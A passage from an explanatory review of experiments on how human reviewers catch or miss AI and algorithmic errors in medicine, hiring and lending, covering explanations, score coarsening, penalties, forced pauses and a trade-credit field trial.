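If the pattern holds, reviewers will add less as models improve, because the AI will outperform them on more tasks. In the generative AI experiments, it already outperformed people by a clear margin on decisions, though not on creative work. One alternative is to give people and the AI the parts of the task that each does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had split the work in advance, too few to establish a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the newer set when the work was divided,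 but they treat this as exploratory because those experiments may differ from the others in other ways.

### What the reviewer knows that the system does not

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its decisions if she has information it lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

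The researchers traced the missing benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own evidence. The second mistake, called correlation neglect, can have a large effect. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common among patients who have it. Seeing the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 per cent. If the AI raises an alarm because of the same shadow, the probability is still 31 per cent. But a radiologist who counts the alarm as separate evidence of equal strength multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:9, a probability of 64 per cent.

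Giving the AI too little weight leads a radiologist to dismiss a correct prediction about something she missed. Double counting makes her overconfident when she and the AI agree, so she is less likely to catch a mistake they share. Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless someone can correct these habits, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This suggests that a loan officer's interview with an applicant may be valuable, but that the bank could still lose the benefit if it relies on her to mentally combine the interview with the score.

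Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied reviewers who had no extra information. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each of 20 profiles listed nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. Participants received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers chose the recommendations so that the two sources almost always agreed. The recommendation automatically became the participant's answer in one group, while participants in the other group could change it first.

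The group that could make changes did slightly worse. Its predictions missed the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 in the group that could not. Participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, even though the form already contained the recommended number. They changed the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, slightly less often than the rest (60 per cent against 64 per cent). When they did change them, they made smaller adjustments (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

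A likely explanation is that participants had no way to spot the large errors. Both they and the model used only the nine facts on the screen. If a student with an ordinary profile got the top score in the test, nothing in the profile would have suggested such a high score. Similarly, a loan officer who has the same credit file as the model would find nothing in it to show that an apparently sound borrower will later lose his job.

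The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and experts who knew American schools might have done better. The participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. But many oversight rules assume that people will step in most where the system is most wrong, and these participants stepped in slightly less there.

When participants changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the model than if it came from a person. Being able to change recommendations also raised the share of choices in favour of the model over the human adviser by 7 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Sele and Chugunova describe this as a trade-off, since a right to override can make people more willing to use an algorithm but make its results less accurate. A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting in a bank where staff would otherwise ignore a good model.

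### Discriminatory advice in lending and hiring

An AI can also be wrong by treating groups unfairly, and lawmakers often expect human reviewers to prevent this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test of that expectation among professional decision-makers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (HR).

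The applicants were real people whose results had been measured. The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, which represented a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, which represented a loan, each person received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment turned this into 300 units, and they could return as much or as little as they liked to the lender.

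The researchers trained two kinds of model on these results. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality, which reduced the lending model's measured accuracy from 92 to 85 per cent. Both figures may be too high because the team had no separate test data.

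Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's recommendations and a third saw the generic AI's. The screen showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

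Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the gender bias turned against women, and the AI's recommendations also pushed choices against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, despite the warning.

This happened even though the reviewers often overrode the AI. When it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by following the AI every time, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The overrides did not protect women, because they weren't aimed at the discrimination. To remove it, reviewers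 would have had to reverse only the recommendations that depended on gender.

The researchers had also worried that a prejudiced reviewer might use even a fair AI as a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as strongly whether they used either AI or none.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest why a reviewer might let discrimination through. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. A loan officer with this attitude will protect an applicant only when doing so also serves the bank.

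Participants also thought they were better than the AI at judging soft information and doubted that it could rate an interview. They complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission addressed both points in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which recommends writing override guidelines and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and the experiment had no real loans or jobs at stake. The professionals also had to choose between two applicants, so the experiment measured whom they preferred, not whether they would have refused both.

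American participants followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment led by the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to pick three of five job candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, and another two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers had matched these four on qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to read all five résumés, roughly the pace of real screening.

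Participants first chose without AI, then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched rates the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed them. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Since participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated probability that they favoured the white group, with the AI's own rate in brackets.

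| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Recommend only white candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Recommend only the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

Participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's when its bias was moderate, and differed measurably, but not by much, when the bias was severe. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still moved towards them. For well-paid jobs, a severe bias against white candidates reduced these participants' probability of favouring the white group by about 45 percentage points.

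In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. The clearest support comes from participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them. When the AI's severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, it changed their choices by only 4 points on average. Equally severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. They apparently recognised only the kind of discrimination they had heard of. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand tended to make less stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

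Wilson's participants followed the AI closely, while the European professionals overrode it almost half the time. One reason may be that the candidates in Wilson's experiment were equally qualified, so participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without passing over a stronger candidate. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and the researchers had asked these professionals to state their own preferences first. The experiments also differed in participants, time pressure and warnings, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

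Because the candidates had matched qualifications, the 90 per cent figure also does not show that a recruiter would pass over a clearly stronger candidate because an AI said so. It does show how bias can go unnoticed when people review decisions one at a time. Someone who interviews two white candidates and one Black candidate from an evenly matched group has made no mistake that a colleague could point to, and the harm appears only when someone counts the decisions together.

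### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Many trials of language models with professionals test whether the model helps. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), for example, compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had conventional resources. That design measures the value of the advice, but not how often doctors catch the model's mistakes, because researchers need to plant mistakes to measure that.

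Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians catch AI errors in a randomised trial, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, they enrolled 50 physicians and trained all of them in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician then worked through six written cases. One group could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other group's suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could ignore the suggestions, and the people who scored their answers did not know which group each physician was in.

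AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, gives the average accuracy as 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. The second figure covers three cases with error-free advice and three with errors. If those physicians did as well as the other group on the error-free cases, they scored about 62 per cent on the cases with errors, a drop of 23 points. Training and the freedom to reject the advice therefore did not stop wrong advice from lowering accuracy, though a score of 62 per cent suggests that the physicians did not simply copy it.

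The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether a doctor with a partly faulty model does worse than a doctor without one. It was also small. Half the cases in the affected group contained an error, and in that respect the test was easy, because doctors had frequent reason to doubt the model. A loan officer whose model is wrong 5 per cent of the time may see no obvious mistake for weeks.

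### Stakes, workload and learning

The European professionals earned about €4 to €6 for their choices, and Sele and Chugunova's participants an average bonus of about 6 Swiss francs. With a real loan, a bank can lose thousands of euros and a family can lose its home. Higher stakes might make a reviewer read more carefully, but they might also make her refuse more applicants to protect her record. An experiment with small payments can't show which effect is stronger.

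Laboratory sessions are also short. The physicians had six cases, the professionals twelve pairs and the Swiss participants twenty profiles. Wilson and her co-authors imposed a realistic time limit, but their whole session took about 25 minutes. Participants did not have a queue of other files or a manager asking why they were behind. Overload at work could therefore make real catch rates lower than those measured in the laboratory.

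The largest gap concerns how reviewers change as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, only 51 of which dealt with such changes. It separates four effects, which a lending example can illustrate. Suppose loan officers who have never used a model decide 80 per cent of files correctly, those using one for the first time 86 per cent, and those who have used it for six months 78 per cent, because they have stopped reading the files closely.

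The immediate effect of the model is then a gain of 6 points. The habituation effect, which compares long-standing users with first-time users, is a loss of 8 points. The bank cares about the global effect, which is the sum of the two, a loss of 2 points. If the model goes offline and the long-standing users get only 75 per cent of files right without it, the skilling effect is a loss of 5 points compared with officers who never had a model. A half-hour experiment measures little beyond the immediate effect, so researchers who ran one would conclude that the model helps.

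Reviewers can also get better at catching a model's errors as they use it. A loan officer who sees which loans default may learn where the model is weak and override it more accurately in her second year than in her first week. Trials that show the same person advice on some cases and hide it on others can misestimate the effect of the advice, whether reviewers get better or worse with exposure, because what they learn from the advice carries over to the cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to start and stop using the system at different times, with some using it throughout and some never. A bank with dozens of loan officers could run such a trial in a few months.

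## Experiments on how the review is designed

A bank can change how many of a model's errors an officer catches, without replacing the officer or the model, by changing what it shows her and when, how it pays her, and how far it lets her depart from the model's answer. Some of these changes only make her more or less willing to override the model, while others make her better at telling its errors from its correct answers. Researchers can distinguish these effects only by measuring both the share of errors she catches and the share of correct answers she overrides, and few experiments report both.

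### Explaining the model's reasons

An explanation can show a reviewer that the model decided for a bad reason. If the screen shows that the model rejected the couple on parental leave because their income had halved, an officer who knows when they return to work can see the mistake. But an explanation can also make a reviewer doubt a right answer or find a wrong one more convincing.

Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl found that explanations can make people more suspicious of an AI's predictions without helping them judge those predictions better. In their experiment, which Gallaga summarises, an AI used people's biographies to predict whether they were teachers or professors, and participants who read the same biographies could override it. Some explanations highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words related to gender,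 such as "he" or "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender-related words, but these overrides were no more accurate.

If the same proportion of overrides was correct in both cases, the extra overrides raised the false-override rate as well as the catch rate. A highlighted "she" suggests the model used gender, but it doesn't show the prediction is wrong. A woman labelled a teacher partly because of her gender may well be a teacher.

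Explanations can also make people follow the AI too readily. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted incorrect advice. Explanations that included examples increased switching to correct advice by 0.3 to 32.9 per cent compared with explanations that only listed features, which means there were fewer false overrides (rejections of correct advice). But they reduced resistance to incorrect advice by 1.0 to 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation, so people caught fewer of the AI's errors. The size of each effect is uncertain because the ranges are wide. A loan officer who sees three similar borrowers who defaulted may find the AI's advice to refuse a loan more convincing, whether or not it is right.

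Reviewers may not notice that an explanation has failed to help them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy and the explanation did not improve it further, yet their average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations of the fairness of the AI's recommendations slightly improved decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias.

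*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and reports that explanations showing how much each feature counted rarely help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. These explanations describe how the model reached its answer but often give the reviewer no way to check whether the answer is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used a task where people could check the answer. An AI predicted which exit a maze led to, and one type of explanation highlighted its path, which a person could trace. The paper reports that explanations can make people less likely to follow wrong advice.

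A lender could apply this by showing an officer facts she can verify, such as "Income fell by half in March", which she can check against the employment contract, rather than "Income contributed 30 per cent to this refusal". It may also help to tell her where the model is weak. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which explanations that revealed an AI's limitations did more than generic explanations to improve decisions about when to rely on it.

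### Showing less of the score

A loan officer who sees a score of 62 may give it too little weight. The bank could instead tell her only whether the score is above or below a threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, explain why showing less detail can improve decisions and where to set the threshold.

An officer who combined all the evidence correctly would do best with the exact score, which is the applicant's estimated chance of repaying. An officer who trusts her own impressions too much may do better if she learns only whether the score is above 50 per cent, the level above which approval makes sense. Suppose that when an applicant makes a poor impression on her, she approves only if the score is at least 70. If she sees exact scores, she wrongly refuses such applicants when they score between 50 and 69. If she learns only that the score is above 50, it could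 be as high as 100, so she might guess 80 and approve. Similarly, when an applicant impresses her, the message "below 50" can stop her from approving someone who scores 40.

However, a very stubborn officer who is told only "above 50" might refuse an applicant she would have approved had she known the score was 97. The method benefits the bank only if such cases are rarer than the ones the coarse message corrects.

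To choose the threshold, the bank first works out when the score by itself would justify a loan. If a repaid loan earns B, a default costs L and the chance of repayment is p, approval is worth

p·B − (1 − p)·L

This is zero when p = L / (B + L). If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is 91 per cent, which is where the bank in the earlier example stopped lending.

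The best threshold could differ from this one because moving it has two effects. Raising it from 50 to 60 changes the message for everyone who scores between those values. It also makes "above" a stronger endorsement and "below" a weaker warning, which changes how often officers follow each message. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the simple threshold is close to the best one if small changes to the threshold hardly affect who follows the message, and if the cases in which officers follow the message resemble the rest.

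The experiment tested this on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five arrangements, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Both kinds of mistake cost the same, so the threshold should in theory have been 50.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
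| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The threshold of 50 produced better results than every other arrangement, and specialists decided about 7 per cent faster with it than with the exact score. The poor results at 30 and 70 show that the benefit depends on the threshold, so a bank that picks its categories by habit may gain nothing. Lenders already use such categories. For example, the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run systems that return results like "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer".

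The model alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time. For every 100 applications, specialists shown the exact score must therefore have wrongly overridden at least 12 of its 82 right decisions, a false-override rate of at least 15 per cent. With the threshold of 50, the minimum falls to 8, or 10 per cent. Overrides did less harm under the threshold design, but they still made decisions less accurate overall.

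The experiment gave specialists little chance to be useful, because the model had all their information and more, and they could not interview the applicants. Home Credit also knew the outcomes only of loans it had approved, a problem called selective labels, so the experiment could not test decisions about applicants the lender had rejected. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that coarsening brought no benefit over showing the exact probability in their fact-checking experiment.

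### Model quality and the reviewer's effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how reviewers could make worse decisions with a better model, even when they keep the final say.

In his model, a recruiter sees an AI's score s, between 0 and 1, for a candidate who is either good or bad. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1 − s)^(a−1), where a measures the AI's precision. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both groups and the AI is useless. As a rises, the scores of good candidates crowd towards 1 and those of bad candidates towards 0. If a share p of candidates is good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

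p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the AI or read the file carefully. Reading reveals the truth but takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1 to her. She therefore reads only when her risk of a mistake without reading is greater than C.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, she reads 80 of every 100 files and makes about 10 mistakes in 1,000. With an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, she reads 49 of every 100 and makes about 16 mistakes in 1,000. If the AI improves to 95 per cent, she reads even fewer files, but her mistakes fall back to between 9 and 10 in 1,000 because the AI is rarely wrong.

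Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software job. The applications were based on real people whose mathematical ability an international survey had measured. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that was right more than 99 per cent, about 85 per cent or about 75 per cent of the time. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback on all 12, and then judged the 32 that counted.

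Recruiters followed the AI's recommendations 74 per cent of the time when the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and 53 per cent of the time when it was 75 per cent accurate. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the better AI spent no more time than recruiters without AI.

The evidence that this effort produced better decisions is weak. Recruiters were right about 72 per cent of the time without AI, 74 per cent with the better AI and 75 per cent with the weaker one, and the difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident they were, but this difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06) and came mostly from the more experienced recruiters.

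The recruiters with the better AI could also have scored 85 per cent by copying it. They lost 11 points by overriding it in about a quarter of cases, so over-reliance was not their main problem. The published averages imply that they caught about half of its errors and wrongly overrode about 22 per cent of its correct decisions. The same calculation implies that recruiters with the weaker AI caught more than 90 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrode about 31 per cent of its correct decisions. These estimates are rough, since 90 per cent looks too high for people who were right 72 per cent of the time unaided, but they suggest that recruiters overrode the weaker AI more often both when it was wrong and when it was right.

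Dell'Acqua's theory leaves out false overrides because it assumes that careful reading always reveals the truth. Under that assumption, distrust of the AI can only help, since it makes the recruiter read more. But if a bank's officers also misread files, giving them a worse model to keep them alert could increase mistakes. To justify this, the bank would have to show that its officers do better with the weaker model than the stronger model does alone. The recruiters did about 10 points worse than the stronger model alone.

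### Paying people less for each mistake

Reviewers may use advice carelessly when mistakes have no consequences for them. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether money changes this. They presented a bonus as something participants would lose by making mistakes, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

In the first experiment, 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answers. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. One group expected fixed pay. The other group lost 80 cents of a possible $2 for each mistake on one set of reviews, and 10 cents of a possible $1 on another set.

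People facing the larger penalty switched from a wrong initial answer to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay did (p = 0.008), but they were no better at resisting incorrect advice (p = 0.995). People facing the smaller penalty resisted incorrect advice less often than people on fixed pay did (p = 0.013). Haduong and Smith suggest that people were less careful when they would keep some of the bonus even after a long run of mistakes.

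All of these effects were tiny, and accuracy stayed at 48 to 49 per cent, no better than chance. Penalties could make participants think harder about the advice, but they still couldn't tell a fake review from a real one. Loan officers have a credit file to read, so pay might affect them more.

In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. The larger penalty no longer significantly increased switching to correct advice. People under the smaller penalty again resisted incorrect advice less than people on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith suspect that the explanations were too persuasive, although they found no significant effect of explanations in their statistical models across the two experiments.

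### Deciding first and other forced pauses

Asking an officer to decide before she sees the model's answer should counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Designs like this, which make people think at the moment of decision, are called cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of showing people an AI's suggestion. Some participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. Others waited 30 seconds for it, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary ones, in which people immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, with or without a warning when the AI was unsure.

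The analysis included 199 participants, who were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and then choose a replacement. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, participants using an ordinary design picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those using a design that forced them to pause. Participants without any AI were right 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the pauses recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

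Across all the meals, however, the pauses made almost no difference. People identified the ingredient 57 per cent of the time with them and 56 per cent without. Since people caught more of the AI's errors with a pause, they must have lost some accuracy on the meals it got right. The averages imply that they answered wrongly on about 33 per cent of those meals with a pause and 28 per cent without, although this 5-point gap is within the experiment's margin of error.

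If that gap is real and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the pauses reduce mistakes only when the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. In every 1,000 decisions by a loan model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same changes would correct about 10 more mistakes and introduce about 48 more. A bank would do better to require a pause only on files the model marks as uncertain.

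Reviewers may also resist designs that make them pause. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Officers who dislike deciding before they see the AI's answer can type anything to reach the next screen.

People may defend their first answer even when they gave it sincerely. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, when a person and the AI disagreed, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of the person adopting the AI's answer. This helps a confident officer keep a correct answer, but it doesn't protect applicants when the officer is wrong.

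Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether loan specialists saw the application or the score first, and whether they had to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the second. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions, so the evidence from lending gives little reason to expect much from changing the order of judgment. Experienced loan specialists may form a view of a file regardless of what they see first, unlike members of the public judging photographs of food, who may have no view to start from.

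### Allowing only small adjustments

In a 2018 paper on reducing algorithm aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A bank might therefore get its officers to use a model while limiting how far they can change its output.

A tight limit on how far people can change a recommendation reduces the effect of both good and bad overrides. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment on predicting students' ranks, a limit of 2 percentiles on each change would have kept participants from making any recommendation much worse. But it would also have left a recommendation that was 26 percentiles off at least 24 off.

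For yes-or-no decisions, a bank could let officers override only scores close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 600 and officers can override scores within 20 points of it. An officer then can't approve a friend who scores 450, and her overrides are limited to applicants for whom the model's decision is least certain. But if the couple on parental leave score 540, she can't help them, however clear their employment contracts are. The bank could make an exception when a document supports the override.

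### Showing uncertainty, and hiding it

A model can also display how confident it is, which helps only if the officer does better than the model on the uncertain cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions. The participants struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

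In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, regardless of the type of explanation they saw. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study in which AI assistance improved doctors' diagnoses more when it included confidence scores, possibly because the doctors had more to contribute on cases where the AI was unsure.

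Most systems show a single score without showing how easily it could have been different. Two equally good models can disagree about the same person, so an applicant's outcome might depend on which one the institution installed. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this in a real admissions round at a selective American university, with 19,545 applications.

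The researchers built two models in the same way but trained one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate at predicting past decisions, yet they gave 73 per cent of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model the score came from, and they never saw the other score or any measure of uncertainty.

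Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The officers apparently relied on essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities more than on the score. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, as expected when a model is trained to predict the same office's decisions.

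The experiment doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. The margin of error runs from a small decrease in the admission rate to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. At the upper end, being scored by the model that rated them higher would raise applicants' chance of admission by about a quarter.

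The result also can't show that the officers were right to give the score little weight, because no one can say which admissions were correct. A loan officer who gave a credit score as little weight would protect applicants from arbitrary variation in the score, but would also discard any accurate information it contained.

### Measured effects on both rates

In the table, "inferred" marks rates calculated from published averages. In the experiments on example-based explanations and on pay, the catch rate covers only cases that people first got right, and the false-override rate covers only cases they first got wrong.

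| Design choice | Experiment | Catch rate | False-override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation highlights gender | Schoeffer and colleagues, in Gallaga | Probably higher (inferred from 4.5 points more overrides) | Probably higher (inferred) |
| Explanation includes examples | *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Lower than with no explanation | Lower than with a list of features |
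| Score cut at 50 instead of shown in full | Dreyfuss and Hoong | No separate figure; accuracy rose from 70% to 74% | Minimum fell from 15% to 10% (inferred) |
| AI that is 75% accurate instead of 85% | Dell’Acqua | Higher (rough inference) | From about 22% to 31% (rough inference) |
| Large penalty for mistakes instead of fixed pay | Haduong and Smith | No detectable change | Slightly lower |
| Small penalty for mistakes instead of fixed pay | Haduong and Smith | Slightly lower | No detectable change |
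| Forced pause | *To Trust or to Think* | From 8% to 27% (the only rate measured) | From about 28% to 33% (inferred) |
| Small adjustments only | Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey | No figure; people used the algorithm more | No figure |
| Higher of two models' scores shown | Lee and colleagues | Not measurable, since no decision is known to be correct | Not measurable |

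## Field experiments in lending and banking

The loan specialists who saw coarsened scores judged real applications, but nobody lent money based on their answers. In a field experiment, researchers work with a lender, randomly assign its staff or applications to different conditions, and track what happens to the loans. The staff may have customers they want to keep, and may know things about those customers that a laboratory study could not provide.

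### A slider for trade creditors

A company that delivers goods and lets the customer pay later is making a loan, known as trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a trial with 428 suppliers that offer trade credit, all subscribers to a credit-information service called Credit2B. The service's neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time, then recommended a credit line, the most the supplier should let that customer owe.

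Before the trial, many employees had little room to depart from the credit line the model recommended. Most suppliers used the Credit2B report as paperwork for approving a loan, and some allowed no deviation or required a senior manager's approval. The researchers and Credit2B added a slider to the screen, which started at the model's credit line and could be moved towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Moving it changed the credit line in the report itself, so employees could use their own judgment and still have the right document on file. An email told users to move the slider if they had proprietary information about a customer.

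The slider allowed graded overrides. Raising the credit line of a customer the model scores poorly resembles a low-side override, and cutting the line of a customer it scores well resembles a high-side override.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B released the slider to a randomly chosen half of the suppliers. The other half kept the old screen, and neither group knew about the experiment. Random assignment matters because suppliers that choose to give staff more discretion probably also differ in how they pay and supervise them. The researchers then compared the changes in the two groups, which removes the effect of anything common to both, such as a slow January.

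Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers measured how far each customer's actual debt was from the recommended line. The average gap started at about 51 per cent of the recommended line in both groups, then rose by 18 percentage points more in the slider group. For a customer with a recommended line of $100,000, that is an additional gap of about $18,000. Total lending did not detectably change, so employees mostly moved credit between customers. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and they shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

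On average, the extra discretion helped. Over the next two months, the share of credit that went from current to overdue fell by 13 per cent more in the slider group than in the other group. The paper calls this default, but it counts payments up to 30 days late, which is much less serious than never repaying. The likelihood that a supplier would send a debt to a collection agency, which is more serious than a late payment, also fell more in the slider group.

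The gain was concentrated among private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for private firms with a social media account, the slider made no detectable difference to late payment. Costello and her co-authors infer that the model already made good use of unconventional public data, so the employees' knowledge helped only with firms that had little public data.

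Notes in the suppliers' files give examples of that knowledge. One employee had heard a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another had an email in which a customer's employee admitted that his firm often asked him to delay cashing his paycheck. He promised that the firm would eventually pay the supplier because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. Suppliers had recorded such a comment for 18 per cent of the loans with large deviations from the model and 6 per cent of those with small ones. A model could in principle read these notes, but someone first has to talk to the customer and write down what they learn.

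Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider group's credit risk got worse. Late payments rose relative to the control group, though this estimate is only borderline significant, and debts were slightly more likely to go to a collection agency. But the slider group's sales orders grew by 68 per cent more than the control group's. Costello and her co-authors suggest that employees knowingly offered risky credit to win business.

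The evidence for that bargain is weak. The order figures cover each supplier's customers as a whole, so they cannot show that the extra orders came from the contested customers. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 4 per cent to more than 100. But if the explanation is right, some overrides that look like mistakes in a report on credit risk were deliberate. An employee can weigh a lost sale against a late bill, which a model trained only to predict late payment cannot do. The customer may still end up owing more than it can pay.

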